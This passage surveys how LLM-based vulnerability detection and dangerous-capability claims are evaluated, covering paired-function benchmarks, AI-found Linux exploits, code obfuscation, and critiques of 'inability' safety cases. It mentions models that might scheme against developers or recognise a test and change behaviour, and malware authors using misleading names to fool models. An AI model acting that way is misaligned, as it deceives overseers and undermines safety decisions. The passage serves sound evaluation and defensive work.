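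In *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026) tested newer models on 200 PrimeVul pairs. Claude Opus 4.8 got 9% right, GPT-5.2 8% and Grok 4.3 18%. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller open model, got 17%. They also assembled a test of 1,000 pairs from several sources. The table shows the percentage of pairs with each outcome and includes a hypothetical model that always answers "vulnerable".

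| Model | Both right | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4 | 53.0 | 17.9 | 3.7 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.7 | 44.3 | 23.7 | 11.2 | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7 | 53.3 | 27.1 | 1.9 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1 | 81.9 | 5.1 | 1.9 | 0.67 |
| Always "vulnerable" | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |

Many papers report only F1, calculated over single functions. On F1, GPT-5.2 ties for first place with the model that never looks at the code. The share of correct pairs is also incomplete, because it doesn't show how often a model is right when it gives the two functions different answers. Opus 4.8 got fewer pairs right than Qwen3-8B, but when its two answers differed, it was right about nine times as often as it was wrong, compared with less than twice as often for Qwen3-8B. Opus 4.8 could recognise some of the repairs, although it usually gave both versions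 the same answer.

Some of these pairs may have no answer a model could find. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024) shows that a function is often dangerous only because of how other code calls it. If another part of the program already limits names to 64 characters, the unchecked copy is harmless. Cichoń and Dmitruk gave the models one function at a time and did not measure how well human experts do, so the low scores may partly reflect missing context.

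Missing information is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. Cichoń and Dmitruk trained a probe, a simple classifier, on the internal activity of open models. On pairs of flawed and repaired code of nearly equal length, the probe typically rated the flawed version riskier 78% of the time, while the written verdicts of the six models they compared were at or slightly above chance. But the probe did little better than chance when the repair removed code, so it may have learned mainly that repairs tend to add certain kinds of line.

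Extra reasoning steps and retrieved background knowledge have helped only modestly on PrimeVul, where guessing would score 50%. In *REVA*, Lbath and Amini (2026) ran two detection systems of this kind on three open models and measured accuracies of 52% to 59%. Their own system, which also uses a model's internal activity, reached 60.0%. It had scored 66.2% in cross-validation on older code, and they attribute the drop to changes in newer code, which is what a tool would have to check in practice.

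### Finding flaws with a whole program and a computer

Results look very different when a model can explore a whole program and run it. *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that one $1.2 million run produced 948 working attacks on the core of the Linux operating system, each giving an attacker full control. The model also wrote a patch for each flaw. A third of the flaws were already under public discussion, according to *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* (Fadilpašić, 2026), so the model may have had help finding those. The others are hard to attribute to published reports, and a working attack proves that a flaw is real.

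The gap has therefore closed for finding many exploitable flaws in a large program. The Linux result does not measure how many flaws the system missed, and that number matters more to a defender who wants to know whether a program is safe.

*AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) describes how the company Echo had Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 search the same three open-source projects. After Echo removed repeats and false alarms, 121 potential flaws remained. Of these, 100 appeared in only one model's results, 20 in two models' results, and one in all three. The models found about 48 each on average, so the average model missed about 60% of the 121. If there were other flaws that none of the models found, it missed an even larger share of the total. Some of the differences could be chance variation between runs, but that would also be a reason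 to distrust a single scan that finds nothing.

False alarms are easier to deal with than missed flaws, since someone can check each report. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. When a scan finds nothing, no similar check can prove that the code has no flaws.

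### Renamed and obfuscated code

An attacker can also rewrite harmful code so that it does the same thing but looks different. If a program that deletes a user's files has a function called `erase_all`, renaming it `save_backup` doesn't change what the program does, so an analyst who follows the logic should reach the same conclusion. Other obfuscation methods make the logic itself harder to follow. Control-flow flattening breaks a program into numbered pieces and uses a loop to choose which piece runs next. Virtualisation translates the program into instructions for a custom-made interpreter, which the analyst must also understand.

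If a model fails only after renaming, it was probably relying on the names. If it fails after virtualisation, the reason could instead be the extra work, as with the lengthened puzzles that Borah and colleagues used.

*A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models and two coding agents on code in four languages, obfuscated with 19 methods. Virtualisation and mixing in a second programming language hurt detection most. Some methods helped the models find flaws, apparently by removing misleading clues. This is good evidence that the models had been using surface features of the original code. The agents found more flaws than the models did alone, but obfuscation affected them too.

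Studies disagree about whether reasoning makes models more robust to obfuscated code. Li and colleagues found that reasoning models did better on ordinary code but were more sensitive to obfuscation, perhaps partly because they had more accuracy to lose. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026), which tested how well models and people understand obfuscated code, reports that reasoning models were more robust. It also warns that malware authors could use harmless-looking names in their code to make a model confidently declare it safe.

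A model may follow the logic of a piece of code correctly and still repeat a misleading name from it. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) reports cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 explained the code correctly and used the wrong name in the same reply. An analyst who searched that reply for suspicious names would be misled despite the correct explanation. A test should therefore score the part of the output that people or other programs will use.

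### When failure is used as reassurance

If a model fails a test of a dangerous skill, such as breaking into computers, evaluators may conclude that it is safe to release. This is called an inability argument. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) applies the term to the model before developers add safeguards, and recommends testing the model both before and after. Otherwise evaluators could mistake a refusal that comes from safety training for a lack of skill, and an attacker who got around the safeguards could still use the skill.

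Google DeepMind made an argument of this kind when it claimed that a model could not scheme, or secretly work against its developers, because it did poorly on tests of stealth and of awareness of its own situation. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) objects that the tests measured behavior on particular tasks, while the claim was that the model lacked an ability. Drawing on experience in other safety-critical industries, the paper concludes that such tests can't provide enough assurance on their own for a high-stakes decision.

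*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) adds that a model might recognize a test and change its behavior, and that two of the case's claims relied on the same testing method, so neither independently supported the other. It argues that there are strong reasons to drop the inability argument and rely on controls that would limit the damage even if the model had the ability.

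If evaluators rely on a model being unable to do something, they need to have tried hard to get the model to do it. On EsoLang-Bench, the best score in the Whitespace programming language rose from zero to perfect in three months, when agents with tools replaced prompted models. Evaluators should give a model at least the tools, time and feedback that a capable attacker would have. They should also record how far the model got, because one that found a weakness and then ran out of time is much closer to success than one that found nothing.

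They also need enough runs. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. The highest success rate that *n* failures leave open, at 95% confidence, is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is roughly 3/*n* when *n* is large. An attacker may be able to make many attempts, so even a low rate can matter.

| Failures in a row | Highest success rate not ruled out | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at that rate |
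|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | almost 100% |
| 100 | 3% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |

These figures apply only to the prompts, tools and time limits used in the test.

Finally, the claim needs an expiry date. It should specify the model version, the tools and the budget, and lapse early if any of these changes. EsoLang-Bench suggests that a few months can be too long, because a model's tools and instructions can change much faster than the model itself.

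### A protocol for testing before deployment

The following steps apply to a defensive tool. Steps 1, 5, 6 and 8 also apply to a claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

1. Write down who chooses the inputs, what they can change, and what a mistake would cost. Set the pass mark before seeing any results.
2. Check that the inputs contain the answer. Have experts solve a sample, and replace the part that supposedly carries the information with random data. If the score stays the same, the model is using something else.
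3. Divide the data by whatever will be new in use, such as connections, software projects or dates, and keep each one entirely in training or entirely in testing.
4. Make several kinds of unfamiliar input that preserve the task, such as renamed code, restructured code and rare encodings. Keep at least one kind hidden from the developers until the final test. Pair each harmful input with a similar harmless one, so that a tool that flags everything can't score well.
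5. Test with the tools, time and feedback that will be available in use, or to an attacker. Run a familiar task of the same length and format as a control.
6. Repeat each test, and report refusals, unfinished answers and the number of runs separately from wrong answers.
7. Report the result for each kind of input, and base the decision on the worst kind that an attacker could produce. Test that kind again on new examples, because the lowest of many scores is partly bad luck. If a tool were 90% accurate on all of 20 kinds, with 50 examples of each, the lowest score would typically be about 82%.
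8. Decide what happens to inputs the tool can't handle, for example whether a person reviews them. Set a date for repeating the tests, and repeat them sooner if the model, its tools or the known methods of attack change.
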